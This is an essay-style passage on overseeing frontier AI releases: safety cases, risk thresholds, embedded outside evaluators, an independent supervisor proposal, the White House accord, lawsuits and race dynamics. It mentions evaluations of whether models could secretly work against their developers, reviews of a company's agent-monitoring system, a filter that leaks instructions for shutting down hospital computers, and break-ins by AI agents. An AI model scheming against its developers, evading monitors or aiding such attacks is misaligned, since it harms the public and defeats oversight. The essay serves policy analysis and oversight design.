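Reports tied to a launch also come too late when the company has already been using the model internally for months. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Such a law would have covered the model Anthropic's staff were using heavily in August 2026, which the company had no plans to release.

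### Safety cases and risk thresholds

In several dangerous industries, companies have to make a safety case, a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

For the leaky filter, the company's main claim might be that releasing the model won't give attackers serious help. It could support this by arguing that the filter stops almost every attack, the answers it lets through are harmless, and monitoring catches attackers who keep trying. But one of the 13 successful attacks produced working instructions for shutting down a hospital's computers, so the claim about harmless answers is false. Anyone checking the argument step by step would notice this error, which the failure rate alone doesn't reveal.

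A safety case also needs a standard for "safe enough". The company's limit of 10 in 1,000 applies only to the filter, and the risk also depends on how many attempts attackers make. Suppose they make 20,000 a month. If 1 in 1,000 yields seriously dangerous instructions, as in the tests, the company should expect 20 such successes a month, or 10 if monitoring stops half of them. If the model becomes popular and attackers make ten times as many attempts, the harm rises tenfold while the filter's score stays the same. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on a single success in the tests. A filter that leaked dangerous instructions in an average of 4 out of 1,000 attempts would still show at most one such leak in about 9% of tests this size.

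A risk threshold limits the amount of harm, for example to no more than one serious incident a year. Most companies' safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they don't specify how much harm the company will accept. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ordinary risk management starts by setting criteria for acceptable risk, such as a rule that no single failure may cause loss of life. For frontier AI, they list how to determine acceptable risk as an open problem.

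### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider needs a lot of access to find the weak step in a safety case. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators from outside the company access similar to that of its own staff, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The following month, Anthropic let in six people from METR. The six have company laptops, office space and tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Staff can talk to them as colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants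 Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. An earlier pilot at OpenAI had even tighter limits on publication, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

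| Arrangement | What the evaluators examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Their findings, with no company veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
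| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Results, except those about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents | A broad summary of a 61-page report. They couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions |

METR also has a new assessment at OpenAI, which for now covers only misbehaviour in one large training run. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

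Outside assessors need access to a company's people as much as to its models. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to OpenAI employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, and nobody from the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

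Some staff may not want to talk anyway. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz expects their dismissal to discourage others. All three have criticised the new terms, and although being dismissed gave them an obvious grievance, the written terms largely support their criticism.

Most of this work concerns how models behave, not how companies decide to release them. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices. The closest OpenAI comes to this is a follow-up that it and Transluce plan for early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions. METR's work at Anthropic does cover that company's practices.

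### Giving an outsider the power to stop

Embedded evaluators can publish a warning, but they can't stop a launch. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures to change that. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to affect the outcome. Those people must also have something to lose if they fail to do so.

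Before a company acts on a release decision, it records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone can still reverse it. It adds the outcome afterwards. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. A public summary names whoever made the decision and anyone who overrode a warning, but only an outside supervisor learns who gave the warning. Later reviews judge how the decision was made, so a careful decision is defensible even if the result is bad.

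A **supervisor** is an independent team that works inside the company, as embedded evaluators do, but is paid from a fund that all the companies contribute to. It raises a concern first with a named senior person, then with the board, then with an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor can stop actions on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

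Under the "two clocks" proposal, a company publishes how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. It also states beforehand what reviewers must finish before it takes the next big step. If the company finishes a model every 90 days and each review takes 120, then after two years it has built eight models and the team has checked six. The proposal calls this backlog "review debt". It doesn't claim that a review should always be faster than training, or that a finished review proves a model safe.

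Under the proposal, companies would start with publication alone. A company could name its decision-makers and publish both clocks without slowing down or revealing how its models work. The power to stop a launch would come later, by contract. Its authors think the arrangement would eventually need a law, because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from a contract or move the work abroad.

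The paper supports its design with fifty older examples, from football referees to bank supervisors, and acknowledges that some of these failed. Swiss regulators had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but the bank still collapsed in 2023. The examples show that the measures are practical in other fields, but they don't show that the measures would work for AI. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping records of how they decide.

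### The leaky filter under two checks

Suppose the company has embedded evaluators on the terms METR has at Anthropic. The evaluators can read the tester's notes and learn about the hospital attack, even if the executives' slide has only the word "amber". Executives can still launch, but they have to expect customers and regulators to read about the attack.

Bad publicity can make a company delay a release, but the company may still count revenue in its decision. In the earlier figures, releasing to everyone now was worth +20 to a company that counted its revenue of 50. If a critical report would cost it 25 in lost customers and legal trouble, the total falls to −5 and the company waits. But if the revenue is 500, the total is +445 even with the report, and the company launches.

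Less would change under Apollo's terms. The tester might not be on the approved list, and even if Apollo spoke to the tester, it could publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. But Apollo could tell the public that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Now suppose the company has the full arrangement from *Who Can Say No?* The tester's objection goes into the record in the tester's own words before anyone decides, and a named executive has to answer it in writing, with more than "Amber". If the executive still decides to launch, the supervisor can read both sides and stop the release. The supervisor's pay doesn't depend on the company's sales, so it makes no difference to the supervisor whether the revenue is 50 or 500. This comes close to achieving the aim of OpenAI's rule for its directors, without requiring anyone to ignore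 a sales forecast they have already seen.

However, the supervisor can stop a release only if the model is above the published capability level. If this model falls below that level, the supervisor can do no more than an evaluator could.

### Who can override a release today

President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but it creates no legal duties.

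In December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The company with the leaky filter could therefore meet the hiring deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then launch the next day.

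The federal government can also examine models itself, if companies agree. Newsday reported that under an order Trump signed in June 2026, officials may assess the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. In September, a group of advocates complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework behind this process was confidential. Outsiders can't tell which reasons officials are supposed to consider if they can't read the framework.

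The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have required the government to go to court to block a model. A single attack on a hospital's computers, however serious, would probably fall short of the level of harm the bill required. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have let evaluators work without a licence.

The principles Amodei published six weeks later are much stricter. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds that companies couldn't pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no figures. Mowshowitz supports much of this but worries that the tests and audits might not constrain companies in practice,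 and wants Anthropic to explain how to make sure they do.

Under Amodei's best-known proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The wait wouldn't delay the model's public launch. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait works in a similar way.

A rule that makes a company wait before using a new AI model to build the next one would delay the next one by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build its next model with its old AI, or 120 days with its new one. If it has to wait 75 days before using the new one, it does 75/180 of the work, or about 42%, at the old speed. The remaining 58% takes 70 days with the new model, for a total of 145 days instead of 120. The rule delays the next model by 25 days and gives people 75 days to study the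 new one before it helps build anything.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and two other nonprofits sued in a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits accuse the companies of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, citing recent break-ins by AI agents and company leaders' own warnings about catastrophe, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

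In California, private parties can sue over unfair competition only if they have lost money or property because of it. That probably explains why the nonprofits in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Boston 25 News) claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms from AI. Even if the court accepts that claim, it may hesitate to halt an industry over harms that mostly haven't happened yet. A narrower order would be easier to justify, such as the one Florida requested in September, which would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November.

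California's own suit against OpenAI targets the commercial motive more directly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If a company expected to lose whatever it earned from an unsafe release, it would have little financial reason to go ahead. The state also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. If that argument succeeds, breaking a voluntary pledge such as the accord could become risky.

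| Check | Who could stop a release | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | In force; signing the Code of Practice is voluntary |
| White House Accord | Nobody outside the company | Signed and voluntary |
| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | A leaked draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |
| Amodei's principles | A regulator | A proposal in an essay |
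| The nonprofits' lawsuit | A court | Filed, with no ruling yet |

### Removing the pressure to race

A company under less pressure has fewer bad reasons for its release decisions, so outside checks have less to correct. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown.

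The statement has no legal force, but it matters who signed it, because an executive who thinks rivals would never consider slowing down may not raise the idea with them. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

Amodei's plan of September 2026 builds on the same idea. Companies would first let in embedded evaluators, so that each company can trust what the others report. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

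American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between them to delay new products looks a lot like one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem and told them to take that argument to Congress.

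AI companies would face the same difficulty if they defended a joint pause by arguing that racing makes them careless. Agreeing on how to test a filter is safer, since common technical standards often help customers. The companies can also lobby together for a law that slows them all. Each can slow down on its own after watching what the others do, as long as they haven't agreed to it. If a regulator or court orders every company to wait, the companies haven't made an agreement.

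**Conditional pledges.** A company could promise to pause only if enough others do. To see how this might help, suppose there are five companies, and each one that pauses gives all five, including itself, a safety benefit worth 2. Pausing costs a company 6.

| Companies that pause | Each company that pauses | Each company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | +6 |
| 4 | +2 | +8 |
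| 5 | +4 | – |

All five companies would gain if everyone paused, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Suppose they are offered a pledge that takes effect only if all five sign. A company that refuses gets 0, because nobody pauses, while one that signs gets +4 if the others sign too, so signing is in every company's interest. But a single reckless company can block the pledge by refusing. If the pledge needs only four signatures, no single company can block it, but each would rather be the one left out and get +8.

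Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly suggest that their proposed supervisor's power to stop training and releases should bind companies only after a set number have signed. The antitrust problem remains, because a conditional agreement between competitors is still an agreement. The companies would need Congress to exempt the agreement or a government body to run it.

### Objections to outside checks

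According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that rules aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. Fixed costs favour large firms. If complying costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it, but one with $100 million spends 20%. That is a good argument for exempting small companies, as SB 53 largely does and as Amodei proposes. Exemptions don't stop big companies from shaping the rules for themselves, though, and Anthropic's leaked bill shows that this worry is reasonable. Congress could take evidence from the companies but leave the drafting to people who don't work for them.

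Amodei has written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

The objection is much stronger against a long pause than against a duty to give reasons, which takes a few days of someone's time. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft, which would preserve some of America's lead while companies slowed down. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The American and Chinese governments have already agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so some cooperation is possible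 even while they compete.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to stay has a reason to soften criticism. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the evaluators and who pays their pensions. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might check their work. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

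AI companies could adopt the central fund fairly easily. Random assignment is harder, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to their rivals. Evaluators may also have worked for an AI company or hope to work for one later. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a waiting period before anyone moved from supervising a company to working for it.

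Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports this objection somewhat, because officials with power over releases could use it to punish a company that refused their terms. They could also be too cautious for selfish reasons, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but rarely for patients who went without a useful model.

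Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit a supervisor's power with rules that could apply equally well to officials. An emergency stop would be short, and only a separate independent body could extend it. Companies could appeal quickly. The supervisor would have to record decisions not to act as well as decisions to stop something, and name anyone who overrode a stop. The choice of powers also matters, because an official who can only delay a release can do real damage but can't force a company to build a surveillance tool. If the official had to publish a reason for each delay, the company with the leaky filter could check whether that reason was the hospital attack or the company's politics.
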